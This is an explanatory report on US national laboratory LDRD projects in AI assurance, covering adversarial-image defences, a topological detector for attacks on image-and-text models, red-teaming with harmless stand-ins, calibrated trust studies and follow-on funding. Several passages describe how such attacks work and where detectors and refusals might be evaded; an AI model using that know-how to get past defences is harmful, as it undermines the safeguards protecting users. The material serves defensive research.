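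Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that the attacks used in adversarial training produce images that no longer match their labels. If an attack makes a horse look like a deer, for example, the model still learns to call it a horse. The team did not measure how much harm this does, but it is a reason to check attacked images before training on them.

None of the projects described here tested a defence against someone who deliberately corrupts training data.

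### Detecting attacks on models that combine images and text

Some AI models process both images and text, so an attacker can tamper with either. The Los Alamos team's next LDRD project tried to detect such attacks. In *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments*, Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues (2025) worked with CLIP and BLIP, two widely used models that match images with text.

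These models turn each image and each piece of text into a point in a shared mathematical space. A picture of a circle should end up close to the word "circle". An attack on the picture moves its point away from the matching text, and the team looked for the distortion this causes:

1. The model converts a group of images and their texts into two clouds of points.
2. The researchers join points that lie within a certain distance of each other, then gradually increase the distance. They record when clusters merge and when loops appear and disappear. This technique, called persistent homology, describes the shape of each cloud.
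3. They measure how far the shapes of the two clouds differ.
4. Statistical tests compare the result with what clean data would produce.

The team released the software in December 2025. The software's public record, *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments* (Bhattarai, Vu and Zollicoffer, 2025), names LDRD as the sponsor and lists ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100 as the datasets. NNSA (2025) included the project among its LDRD highlights.

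In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New approach detects adversarial attacks in multimodal AI systems* (2025), the laboratory reports that the method consistently and significantly outperformed existing defences, but gives no detection rates or false alarm rates. Those rates decide whether a detector is useful. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99 percent of attacks but also flags 1 percent of clean inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its warnings would be real. (These numbers are invented.)

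The software's statistical tests compare groups of data, so they are probably better at finding an attack spread over many images than at judging a single image. An attacker who needs to get only one altered image through could be much harder to catch.

### Does a model know when it is likely to be wrong?

Oak Ridge's LDRD project on AI assurance came closest to answering this question. The researchers built models that predict how much water will flow into reservoirs up to 30 days ahead and give a range showing how uncertain each forecast is. Hydroelectric dam operators need that range because they may have to release water early if there is a real chance of a flood.

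Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that the ranges "reliably characterized forecast uncertainty", but its summary gives no figures to support this. The ranges can be checked by counting how often the actual flow falls inside them. If a model gives a 90 percent range every day for a year, the flow should fall inside it on about 328 of the 365 days. If it did so on only 280 days, or 77 percent, the model would be overconfident, and operators would see flows outside the range on 85 days instead of the 37 or so they had planned for.

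A model could pass this test by giving ranges too wide to be useful for planning. A model that passes on past data may also still fail in an unusually wet year, when the operators depend on it most.

The project reported that a related model, which sorts floods by type, correctly classified 92 percent of river floods, 93 percent of storm surges and 80 percent of a slower kind of surge. These figures don't show whether the model's confidence is justified. To find out, the researchers would have to check whether it was less confident about the slower surges, where it was wrong more often.

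### Searching for weaknesses and misuse

Oak Ridge's vulnerability project and Argonne's SAFER-AI both looked for ways AI models can fail or cause harm, but neither laboratory has published figures. Because Oak Ridge withholds its results, outsiders cannot tell which models it tested or whether it found a fix.

The SAFER-AI team built a software framework for red-teaming with harmless stand-ins, and Argonne National Laboratory describes the result as a new benchmark in AI risk management. Argonne's summary does not name the models or report how often the testers succeeded, so readers cannot compare SAFER-AI with other red-teaming methods. Only a more sensitive test could show whether results with the stand-ins apply to the real processes. Developers often train models to refuse requests about weapons, and a model may answer a question about a stand-in because it is harmless. Success with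 a stand-in would then overstate the danger. The tests could also understate the danger if a model knew more about the real process than about the stand-in.

### Do the results apply to the large models of 2026?

The percentages from the image tests, such as 74 percent accuracy on altered photographs, are almost no help in predicting how often a large language model will resist a cleverly worded request. A CIFAR-10 classifier chooses among ten answers, and the test rules limit how much an attacker may change an image. Someone attacking a chatbot can write anything and try again as often as the service allows, and there may be no single correct reply.

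The Livermore study provides a little evidence about general models. GPT-4 correctly labelled 44 percent of the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled Livermore's classifier, while the three people averaged 64 percent. The attack wasn't designed for GPT-4, so the model may have done worse than the people simply because the images were small and unclear. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models could do much better.

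*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), which cites the Livermore study, still treats manipulated inputs as an open problem.

Of the defences described here, adversarial training is the hardest to extend to large models. It made training several times more expensive even for small classifiers, and developers of large models already spend heavily on training. LoRID should be easier to adapt because it cleans an image before any model receives it. A laboratory could add it to a large model that accepts images and would not need to retrain the model. It would still need to test the combination against an attacker who knew about the cleaning, and LoRID would not help against text attacks.

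The Los Alamos detector needs the points that a model calculates for its images and texts. Developers can access these points, and so can anyone running a model with published weights. A laboratory that uses a company's model over the internet usually cannot, so it would have to ask the company to run the detector.

Results can differ widely even between general models. In Argonne's Nepho project on weather charts, OpenAI's models answered 67 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 33 percent for the leading open-source models. The compression studies found similar variation between models, and *Decomposed Trust* (2025) shows that the effect of compression on trustworthiness depends on the model's size. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that a large model will behave like the smaller one it has tested.

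The testing methods are likely to stay useful longer than the scores. An evaluator of a 2026 model can still give the attacker full knowledge of the defence, check that the expected answers are still correct after an attack, and repeat the tests whenever someone compresses the model. These checks need far less computing than training a large model, so they are a realistic use of an LDRD budget.

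## What have funded projects found about when people should rely on AI?

An LDRD project at Sandia found that people trusted an algorithm when its answer matched their own, even if that answer was wrong. Another Sandia project estimated how much an AI model's reading of photographs should count alongside physical measurements. Neither result is firm, because Sandia has published few details of the trust experiment and the photographs show damage from an explosion whose true size nobody knows.

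Even a model whose accuracy has been well tested can do harm if people use it for the wrong cases. *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative* (Feddema, 2021) describes an LDRD campaign that made "AI Usability and Trust" one of its three main subjects. One of its aims was to find measures of trustworthiness that predict whether users will trust a system. Such measures would be useful, but users can also trust an untrustworthy system.

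### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its performance warrants, neither more (over-reliance) nor less (under-reliance).

Suppose a model checks X-ray images of 80 thin welds and 20 thick ones. It is right about 95 percent of the thin welds but only 70 percent of the thick ones. An inspector working alone is right about 80 percent of both. (These numbers are invented.)

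| How the inspector uses the model | Thin welds right (of 80) | Thick welds right (of 20) | Total right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignores it (under-reliance) | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Accepts every answer (over-reliance) | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Accepts its answers on thin welds only | 76 | 16 | 92 |

An inspector who knows only that the model is right 90 percent of the time has good reason to accept every answer. To do better, the inspector needs to know which kinds of answers the model tends to get wrong.

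How much people should rely on AI also depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose the model estimates a 95 percent chance that a weld is sound, a second inspection costs $500 and would find any crack, and a cracked weld in service costs $50,000. Accepting the weld would lose an average of $2,500 (5 percent of $50,000), so the inspector should check it again even though it is probably sound. At these prices, the inspector should skip the second inspection only if the chance of a crack is below 1 percent.

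David Stracuzzi led an LDRD project at Sandia to build such costs into decisions that use machine learning. Feddema says the project was needed because people often confuse predicting something with deciding what to do about it. Feddema reports only the project's plan.

### What people report and what they do

Researchers often measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) point out in *Trust Us* that some researchers use the word for an attitude, the belief that a system will help, while others use it for an intention, the willingness to depend on the system. For example, a driver may sincerely praise a navigation system but still take the usual route to work.

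In their model, people decide whether to use a system by weighing how trustworthy it seems against the risk of doing without it. The researchers compare that decision with the one the true risks would justify. The possible results are appropriate trust, inappropriate trust, appropriate distrust and inappropriate distrust.

Under this definition, people can misuse a system they understand perfectly well, and better information about the AI would not fix that mistake. For example, a driver may know exactly how often the navigation system picks a slow route but still follow it when they shouldn't, because they underestimate their own knowledge of the roads.

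An experiment outside LDRD shows that asking people how much they trust an automated aid does not always reveal how they use it. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants worked with an aid that was right 87 percent of the time. They agreed with it on 71 percent of the trials in which it was wrong. Participants who received an explanation rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for those who did not, but the explanation made no difference to how often they accepted wrong answers.

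### Sandia's experiment with seismic data

Laura Matzen, one of the three who proposed the trust model, led an LDRD project that tested what leads people to trust an algorithm too much or too little. Participants analysed seismic data with an algorithm's help. The researchers varied how much participants could learn about how the algorithm worked and whether they could change its settings, to see how the effects differed between users and between tasks.

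The project also produced a new model of trust, probably the one in *Trust Us*. That paper's acknowledgements do not mention LDRD, and its public record lists only the NNSA as sponsor.

Sandia National Laboratories reports that participants' opinions of the algorithm often did not correlate with improvement in their performance. When participants could change the settings, they often chose ones that fitted their own mistaken assumptions about the data. The algorithm then gave a wrong answer, which they trusted highly because it agreed with them.

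For example, an analyst might believe that a seismic wave arrived at 12 seconds when the true time was 14. The algorithm first picks 14. The analyst makes it more sensitive until it picks noise at 12, then takes the match as confirmation.

If an analyst adjusts an algorithm until it agrees with them, the agreement is very little evidence that the answer is right. Suppose there are two possible answers, the analyst is right 80 percent of the time and the algorithm 90 percent, and their errors are independent. They are both right 72 percent of the time and both wrong 2 percent of the time, so when they agree, the answer is right about 97 percent of the time (72 ÷ 74). If the analyst always adjusts the algorithm until it agrees, the answer is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as without the algorithm.

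In earlier slides, Sandia National Laboratories had asked when interactivity helps users and when it confuses or overwhelms them. The experiment found a more specific danger, that users can remove the independence that made the algorithm useful. This fits *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017), which concludes that users often cannot identify a system's best settings. One remedy might be to have analysts choose the settings using data with known answers, before they see the new case.

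Sandia's account omits the number of participants, their experience with seismic data, and how often their changes made the results worse. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people make this kind of mistake, but it cannot show how common the mistake is among working analysts.

#### Does transparency help?

Many researchers hope that people will rely on AI more sensibly if they can see how it works. About 52 percent of the articles reviewed in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describe attempts to improve trust this way.

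The evidence on whether transparency increases trust is mixed. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) collects claims about the two from published papers. Transparency increased trust in 94 of the 103 claims based on uncontrolled observation, but in only eight of the 14 from controlled experiments. The other six were findings of no effect. Several claims can come from one paper, so these are not counts of independent studies.

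More trust is not always better, either. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* had a more encouraging result. Participants used the automation more accurately when they had more information about how it worked, but telling them how confident it was did not have the same benefit.

### Weighing AI evidence against other evidence

Analysts often have to combine an AI model's output with other evidence. Jaideep Ray's LDRD team at Sandia developed PARADIGM, a framework that uses generative AI to help turn sources such as news reports and social media images into numerical estimates.

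The team tested it on the explosion of about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate at the port of Beirut in August 2020. Patel, Krofcheck and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-Aware Multimodal Data Fusion for Yield Estimation*, estimated the size of the blast from seismic recordings, the crater, satellite radar images and street photographs. Their paper names LDRD as the funder. The method works as follows:

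1. Gemma 3, a Google model that processes images and text, examined 685 panoramic photographs. For each one, it gave a probability for each of nine levels of damage, from none to complete destruction.
2. The team gave less weight to photographs that left the model undecided. The basic weight is 1/(1 + H), where H measures the spread of the probabilities in bits. If the model is certain, H is 0 and the weight is 1. If it finds four levels equally likely, H is 2 and the weight falls to one third.
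3. Standard formulas relate the damage at each place to the pressure of the blast, and the pressure to the size of the explosion.
4. A statistical calculation combines the photographs with the other three sources and estimates how much to trust each one.

The last step uses this formula:

p(Y | data) ∝ π(Y) × L₁^γ₁ × L₂^γ₂ × L₃^γ₃ × L₄^γ₄

Y is the size of the explosion, and π(Y) is what the team believed about it beforehand. Each L measures how well a given size explains one source of data. The exponents γ are the trust weights, which add up to 1. If the photographs make one size nine times as likely as another, a trust weight of 0.5 reduces that to three times (the square root of nine).

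| Source | Average trust weight | 95% range for the explosion (kilotons of TNT) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crater | 0.344 | 0.11 to 1.06 |
| Seismic recordings | 0.281 | 0.16 to 0.71 |
| Street photographs, read by AI | 0.221 | 0.03 to 1.97 |
| Satellite radar | 0.154 | 0.02 to 2.08 |
| All four combined | | 0.11 to 1.00 |

The main result, which Sandia repeats in its annual report, is an estimate of 0.34 to 0.48 kilotons. Those two numbers are the most likely value and the average, not a margin of error. The 95 percent range is about six times as wide, so anyone who mistakes the two numbers for the range of uncertainty will rely on the estimate far too much.

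The combined range is also wider than the one from seismic recordings alone. Because the trust weights add up to 1, the four sources together count about as much as a single source would in an ordinary calculation. This prevents false precision when one source is bad, but it also means the photographs did not narrow the best single estimate.

Sandia National Laboratories reports that the analysis found the AI-read photographs more reliable than the radar data. The weights of 0.221 and 0.154 are weak support for that conclusion, because each source started with an expected weight of 0.25 and Patel and colleagues found that the plausible ranges for the weights overlapped substantially.

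A trust weight also depends on the measurements that go into it. The paper's formula gives the explosion's size in kilotons as the crater's diameter in metres, cubed and divided by a million. The team's average diameter of 71 metres gives 0.36 kilotons. The paper also mentions a diameter of 140 metres, which would give 2.7 kilotons, nearly the most that the ammonium nitrate could have produced. With that diameter, the crater estimate would have disagreed with the seismic recordings, and the crater would probably no longer have been the most trusted source.

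The AI model might have underestimated the blast because 447 of the 685 photographs date from October, two months after the explosion, when people had already cleared some of the damage. The weighting in step 2 would not correct for this, because a model can assign high confidence to a low damage estimate for a cleared street.

The team's simulations are better evidence for the method, because the right answers were known. The researchers added errors such as biased measurements and wrong damage labels, and the method's 95 percent ranges still contained the true value about as often as they should. For operational use, the team wants photographs that experts have assessed, so it can check the AI's readings directly.

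The project also investigated two ways to check generative AI in general. One compares its output with a knowledge graph, which is a network of recorded facts. The other, conformal prediction, uses past errors to set a range of plausible answers. Sandia's summary includes no results for either.

### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scorecard to help analysts choosing an AI tool see which of its properties have been tested. LDRD does not appear to have funded the work. The paper's acknowledgements do not mention LDRD, and the record of an earlier talk, *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems* (2024), lists the sponsor as "Other (NNSA)".

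The scorecard has five dimensions, each with four levels: not addressed, basic, systematic and comprehensive. A system must meet every requirement of a level to reach it. The researchers, from Sandia, Los Alamos and Virginia Tech, tried it on ChatGPT with GPT-4 for answering nuclear science questions, and on a set of PhaseNet models for detecting seismic wave arrivals in Italy.

| Dimension | What it covers | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
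|---|---|---:|---:|
| Performance characterization | How well people know the system's accuracy and uncertainty on the task | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | Whether anyone has measured systematic errors and the effect of changed conditions | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | Whether users can understand and predict its output | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Protection against misuse, attack and leaks of information | 2 | 1 |
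| Usability | Whether the interface and instructions suit the user | 3 | 1 |

The scores describe how much people know about a system, so a high score for performance does not mean the system is accurate. PhaseNet reached level 3 because researchers had measured its performance on Italian data and estimated the uncertainty. It found about 80 percent of the wave arrivals, give or take five percentage points. ChatGPT did well on general science tests, but the only public nuclear science test the researchers mention had just 100 questions.

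ChatGPT's scores are for a model several generations old. Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are somewhat subjective, and they did not test whether seeing the scores helps people make better decisions. A user could easily make the mistake of adding up the five scores. ChatGPT would total 10 and PhaseNet 8, but these totals don't show which one to rely on for a particular job.

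### Evidence about the system around the model

An AI model usually runs inside a larger system, and people need confidence in that system too. Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems, one of Sandia's LDRD Mission Campaigns, seeks evidence that the digital controllers in weapons, satellites and infrastructure behave as intended, even under attack. The campaign concerns digital systems in general, so it applies to AI only indirectly.

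One project, led by John Bender, dealt with mathematical proofs about software. Engineers can sometimes prove that a component will never do a certain thing, such as open a valve above a set pressure. But the proof may depend on a sensor sending a new reading every second. If another team connects a sensor that sends one every five seconds, the proof no longer applies.

Checking the whole system at once avoids that problem but can take far too much computing. Three components with 1,000 possible states each have up to a billion combinations (1,000³). Checking them separately means examining 3,000 states, plus the connections between them. Bender's team developed theorems, design rules and software to ensure that what engineers prove about the parts still holds when they put the parts together. Sandia National Laboratories reported that, on one system, an analysis that had run out of memory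 after eight hours could now finish in a minute.

This method cannot prove that an image model will recognise every cracked weld, because nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of what a crack looks like. Engineers might still prove that the controller will keep the valve shut above the set pressure, whatever an AI model recommends. The operator would then need to trust the model less.

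Another project in the campaign, STRATA, uses large language models to describe a system and look for weaknesses in it. Sandia reports that this saves a lot of time. It also raises the question of trust in AI, because if a model leaves a connection out of the description, the analysis may miss an attack that uses it. Sandia gives no error rates for these descriptions.

### What can small laboratory studies show?

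Many studies of trust in AI are small. *CRiDiT* (2026) tested a chatbot that warns users when their trust seems too high or too low. The study had 15 participants, five for each of its three scenarios.

Five testers can be enough to find a flaw in a design, but they are far too few to measure how common a mistake is. If a confusing display misleads 30 percent of users, there is an 83 percent chance that it will mislead at least one of five testers (1 − 0.7⁵). But if four of the five relied on the AI too much, the true share among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 99 percent.

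Small studies can also miss real effects. *Transparent systems, opaque results* had 42 participants and found no significant change in trust from a measure meant to make an aid more transparent. With two equal groups, a study of that size would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The difference in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* was 0.37, so the smaller study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

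The choice of participants also matters. The 2023 systematic review found only three user experiments that recruited experts, outside research on driving. Experts may spot errors that students miss, but they may also be more confident in their own mistaken assumptions, which was the problem in Sandia's seismic experiment.

Another of Matzen's LDRD projects studied how maps of uncertain hazards affect people's sense of risk. It tested non-experts on wildfire maps and specialists from the Department of Energy's Nuclear Emergency Support Team on radiation maps. Changing how a map displayed the hazard consistently changed the perceived risk in both groups. Although the study was not about AI, it is a reason not to assume that specialists will read a model's output correctly.

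Working conditions can also change the results. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories on voice assistants for nuclear safeguards inspectors list time pressure, noise, jet lag, protective equipment and work in a second language. The researchers respond by running experiments designed for that job. *The Impacts of Explainability and Confidence on User Trust*, a paper from the project, names the Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation as its sponsor, so the project appears to have received direct programme funding, not LDRD money.

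Wisniewski and colleagues recommend that experimenters control the true risks, so that they know which decisions are right. For systems already in use, they suggest estimating those risks through observation or simulation. They also want researchers to measure the same things in the same way, which would make it easier to combine the results of many small studies.

Rare errors would still be hard to study. Participants get plenty of practice at noticing mistakes when an aid is wrong 13 percent of the time. A good operational system might be wrong once in 1,000 cases, and its users could stop checking long before they saw an error. Researchers would need about 30,000 ordinary decisions to observe 30 errors. A laboratory could learn faster by planting cases with known answers in analysts' routine work, including some with wrong AI recommendations. It would have to remove the planted cases before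 anyone acted on the results.

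## Does the seed money lead to lasting AI safety programmes?

There is no clear public case of an LDRD project on AI safety that grew into a lasting programme. LDRD has started lasting programmes in other fields, and it may have helped prepare some of the AI safety work that Sandia, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest now do for others. The AI projects are few and mostly recent, so the lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that the seed money fails.

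### What would count as success?

A project's work could outlast its LDRD money in several ways, and each needs different evidence:

- A sponsor takes over the research. The evidence would be a contract or budget line for the same work after the LDRD money ends.
- The laboratory forms a permanent team with its own budget. A new name and a web page are not enough.
- Someone uses a tool from the project to make real decisions. Los Alamos released its software for detecting attacks on image-and-text models in December 2025, but a release does not show that anyone relies on it.
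- People who trained on the project stay and keep working on AI safety. A postdoctoral researcher who studies attacks on AI and then takes a staff job designing lasers is a success for LDRD but not for AI safety.

Winning more LDRD money does not make a project a lasting programme. The Los Alamos team behind LoRID, the method for cleaning images, went on to another LDRD project, which kept the research going but left it dependent on the same competition for funding.

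New money matters because an LDRD project normally has to end within 36 months. Suppose a three-year project costs $1.7 million and produces a good way to test language models. Assuming each specialist costs the laboratory $350,000 a year, a permanent team of four to run the tests would cost $1.4 million a year and exceed the project's total cost within 15 months.

AI safety work depends on this second source of money more than most research does. Sandia National Laboratories used LDRD to help develop a molecule that makes plastics expand less in the heat, and the molecule will keep working if the research stops. But a test of an AI model applies to that model, so when the developer releases a new one, somebody has to run the test again and probably improve it.

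The federal budget calendar makes the gap harder to close. The Department of Energy published its fiscal 2027 request in April 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). To get a new item into that request, a team whose LDRD money ran out in September 2026 would have needed to convince a sponsor well before April, perhaps before the team had its main results. A sponsor with uncommitted money could fund the work sooner.

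Los Alamos National Laboratory has a sensible way to help people across this gap. LDRD pays all the costs of a Director's Postdoctoral Fellow in the first year, 66 percent in the second and 33 percent in any third year. The fellow has to make up the difference by working on sponsored programmes, and so gets to know possible future employers. In late fiscal 2025, the laboratory also began giving project teams more help with planning their next step.

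### How well does LDRD pay off in general?

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LDRD FY25 Program Overview* reports that LDRD received about 6 percent of the lab's funding in fiscal 2025 and contributed to 61 percent of its patents (though the counts given, 88 of 147, come to 60 percent), 32 percent of its copyrights (mostly for software) and 38 percent of its journal articles. At Los Alamos, the shares were 29 percent of patents, 46 percent of software copyrights and 38 percent of unclassified publications. The patent share there has varied between 29 and 54 percent since fiscal 2021, so one year's figure is weak evidence of LDRD's usual contribution.

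The three weapons laboratories also publish longer-term measures. The R&D 100 Awards, in the table below, are an annual prize for new technology. "Top scientific staff" are people a laboratory has promoted to a rank meant for the best 1 or 2 percent.

| Laboratory | R&D 100 Awards with LDRD roots | Top scientific staff with LDRD experience |
|---|---:|---:|
| Livermore | 45% (10 years) | 74% (10 years) |
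| Los Alamos | 63% (10 years) | 92% (10 years) |
| Sandia | 70% (20 years) | 75% (15 years) |

Individual histories are more convincing than these percentages because they show how one step led to the next. Proton radiography, which uses a beam of protons to film the inside of an explosion, began at Los Alamos with two LDRD projects in 1995 and 1997. Chris Morris and colleagues built their first device around a magnet from a cancer research beamline. Demonstrating it won them a little money for a larger test, and by the early 2000s the laboratory had a full facility that other scientists could use. LDRD paid for further improvements in 2001 and 2011.

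This is about as good as seed funding gets, but the project had advantages that AI safety research may lack. Los Alamos already had the accelerator, and its weapons programme needed the pictures. A team that finds a new way to test whether chatbots are honest may have no programme at its own laboratory that needs the test.

#### Why the percentages do not prove cause

The laboratories say that an invention has "LDRD roots" if at least one LDRD project was essential to it. The definition is reasonable, but it gives LDRD full credit however small its share of the cost. If LDRD pays $300,000 for an idea and a sponsor pays $5 million to make it work, the patent counts as an LDRD patent, though the sponsor could just as fairly claim it. The LDRD offices, which have an obvious interest in the answer, also help decide what counts after interviewing the people involved.

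The test for people is much looser, because Sandia counts any senior scientist who led or joined an LDRD project at any point in their career. On average, their first project came 17 years before the promotion. In that time, a large share of ordinary researchers may also have worked on one. If 75 percent of them had, LDRD experience would be no more common among senior scientists than among ordinary researchers.

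Strong researchers are more likely to win LDRD money. They would have produced some patents and papers with other funding, and might well have earned the same promotions. A better test of LDRD's effect would compare proposals that barely won with proposals that barely lost, because the two groups should be similar in quality. A laboratory that ranks its proposals already has most of the data needed for this comparison.

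The comparison with LDRD's share of spending is misleading as well. Much of a weapons laboratory's budget pays for work that was never going to produce a patent, such as maintaining buildings or guarding plutonium. Suppose that out of every $100, $6 goes to LDRD, $14 to other research and $80 to everything else. If every research dollar were equally productive, LDRD would account for 30 percent of the patents (6 ÷ 20) from 6 percent of the money. (These amounts are invented.)

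At Los Alamos, postdoctoral researchers with LDRD support were slightly less likely than the others to be hired as permanent staff in fiscal 2025. LDRD supported 60 percent of those hired, compared with 63 percent of all the laboratory's postdoctoral researchers. Without that comparison, the 60 percent figure could wrongly suggest that researchers with LDRD support were more likely to be hired.

| Fiscal 2021 to 2025 | Hired per year, with LDRD support | Hired per year, without it |
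|---|---:|---:|
| Livermore | 25% | about 10% |
| Los Alamos | 12% | 16% |

These rates divide the number of people hired over five years by the number of postdoctoral researchers, counting each postdoc once for every year at the laboratory. The second Livermore figure is approximate because it comes from rounded percentages. LDRD support is associated with a much higher chance of a permanent job at Livermore and a somewhat lower chance at Los Alamos. The claim that LDRD keeps talent at the laboratories therefore looks much stronger for Livermore. Perhaps Los Alamos uses LDRD to attract people who want academic careers and later leave for universities.

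### What happened to the AI projects?

#### Sandia's Trusted AI initiative

Sandia's Trusted AI Strategic Initiative is the closest thing to a test case, because Sandia planned it as a coordinated effort rather than a single project. Feddema presented its research plan for fiscal 2020 to 2025 at a Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop in November 2021. The plan covered the mathematical foundations of AI, efficient and secure systems, and usability and trust.

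The case for a separate effort at Sandia was that its problems differ from industry's. A company training a model to recommend films has huge amounts of data and can tolerate mistakes. Sandia may have only a handful of examples of a counterfeit weapon part, and an adversary may hide its best tactics until a war starts. One early LDRD project, led by Mohammad Khalil, therefore studied when a model can safely use knowledge from a related problem that has more data. Another, led by Gary Saavedra, tried to detect tampering with models that process a continuous stream of data, where the order of events might reveal an attacker.

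Four years later, trusted AI remained a stated aim of Sandia's research, but the initiative had not led to a visible programme. Sandia's fiscal 2025 report features four large LDRD campaigns, on digital assurance, manufacturing, space systems and pulsed power, but none on trusted AI. The original plan ended in 2025, so the campaign may just have finished as scheduled. LDRD paid for the recent seismic and Beirut projects, so they too relied on seed money. There seems to be no public evaluation of the initiative as a whole.

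The best candidate for follow-on work is the Trust Calibration Maturity Model, a scorecard for AI tools that Sandia researchers helped develop. The initiative listed measures of trustworthiness as a research need in 2021, and by 2024 the NNSA was sponsoring the scorecard, apparently outside LDRD. The initiative may have helped lead to this sponsorship, or the NNSA may have wanted such a scorecard anyway, as many organisations did by then.

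Sandia already had some direct programme funding for AI when the initiative began. In fiscal 2021 the Office of Science's computing programme funded nine AI projects there, and the NNSA's funded seven. Feddema does not say how many of the 16 dealt with trust. But sponsors were willing to pay for AI research at Sandia, so a lack of possible sponsors cannot explain why no trusted AI programme is visible.

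#### Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research

By May 2024 Oak Ridge had set up the Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research to study threats to AI systems and to test very large models. The laboratory also partnered with Vanderbilt University to develop ways of showing that military AI is dependable, starting with autonomous vehicles for the Air Force. A successful seed project ought to lead to a standing centre and a military customer like these.

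The link to LDRD is plausible but undocumented. Oak Ridge's LDRD project on the vulnerability of AI models at scale, which finished in fiscal 2025, covered many of the same topics as the centre. It began around October 2022 if it ran for three years, but around October 2024 if it ran for only one. By the later date the centre already existed, so its researchers may have won the LDRD money because they had the centre's backing.

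#### The TRAINS Taskforce

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce brings together government experts to test AI models for dangerous abilities, before release if possible. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, was its first chair. Ten national laboratories joined, along with the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

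In December 2024, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) announced that it had sent two people to the taskforce (PNNL, 2024). Jessica Baweja is a psychologist who leads the laboratory's work on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas leads its "Generative AI Investment". Hodas's title suggests an internal research fund, and such money usually comes from LDRD, so LDRD may well have helped him build up the relevant skills. However, the announcement does not mention LDRD, and it traces the taskforce to a presidential memorandum on AI and national security. LDRD may have helped the laboratories have suitable people ready, but there is no sign that it led to the taskforce itself.

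Policy could also influence which projects LDRD funds. Argonne's SAFER-AI project, which looked for ways AI could help spread weapons, took place in fiscal 2025, the same year the taskforce began. Argonne may have chosen it partly because the government had just made the subject a priority.

#### How strong is each link?

In the next table, "documented" means a laboratory has publicly described the link, and "plausible" means the subject and timing fit but no document describes the link.

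| From LDRD | To | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Proton radiography projects, Los Alamos | A permanent facility | Documented |
| Trusted AI initiative, Sandia | LDRD research on trust in 2025 | Plausible |
| Trusted AI initiative, Sandia | NNSA-sponsored trust scorecard | Plausible |
| Trusted AI initiative, Sandia | A permanent AI safety programme | Unsupported |
| AI vulnerability research, Oak Ridge | Center for AI Security Research | Plausible, order unknown |
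| Generative AI research, Pacific Northwest | Staff for the TRAINS Taskforce | Plausible, thin evidence |
| LDRD in general | The TRAINS Taskforce itself | Unsupported |

The only documented success has nothing to do with AI. The lack of AI safety successes is weak evidence against LDRD, because even a good seed programme would probably have few by now. If one LDRD project in ten eventually wins a sponsor, there is a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) that none of the four finished projects at Oak Ridge and Argonne that clearly dealt with AI safety would win one. With the seven borderline projects included, the chance is still 31 percent.

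LDRD projects also take years to succeed. Sandia's R&D 100 winners came an average of 5.7 years after the first LDRD work behind them. At that pace, projects that began in fiscal 2023 would succeed around 2028. Security research may have led to classified programmes that the public cannot see.

The stated goal of the Los Alamos director's initiative on AI testing and risk, led by Earl Lawrence, is a working "pipeline for testing, risk assessment, and deployment" of AI across the laboratory. Such projects usually last one or two years, so it should be clear within a year or so whether Los Alamos is paying for the pipeline another way or letting it lapse.

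### What follow-on money exists in 2026?

The national laboratories are getting a great deal of new federal money for AI, nearly all of which seems to be for using AI in science. The largest effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026).

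The $5 billion in commitments comes from more than 15 agencies, according to *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026). Each agency has its own purposes, so an AI safety team cannot simply apply to a single fund. The table lists the main sums connected with the mission, which should not be added together because some may overlap.

| Money announced or requested in 2026 | Amount | Main purpose |
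|---|---:|---|
| Commitments from federal agencies | Over $5 billion | AI in science and other national challenges |
| Contributions from technology companies | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits |
| Request for the Department's AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Supercomputers and partnerships with companies |
| The Department's first call for projects | $293 million | Research methods that use AI |
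| Larger "Phase II" awards | $159 million | AI in fusion, biology, physics and other sciences |

In its first call, the Department of Energy sought "AI-enabled scientific workflows", according to its announcement *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest award was $60 million over three years to help build and run nuclear plants faster, more safely and at lower cost. This award applies AI to nuclear safety, but the announcement gives no amount for AI safety.

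The 12 Phase II awards followed in October and averaged $13 million each. At least nine of them use AI mainly for research in other fields, including a digital model of a fusion machine, a search for better enzymes and the design of chips that can survive in space, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Los Alamos and Sandia, which did much of the LDRD work on trust and robustness, will lead 13 Genesis projects. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, lists their subjects as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

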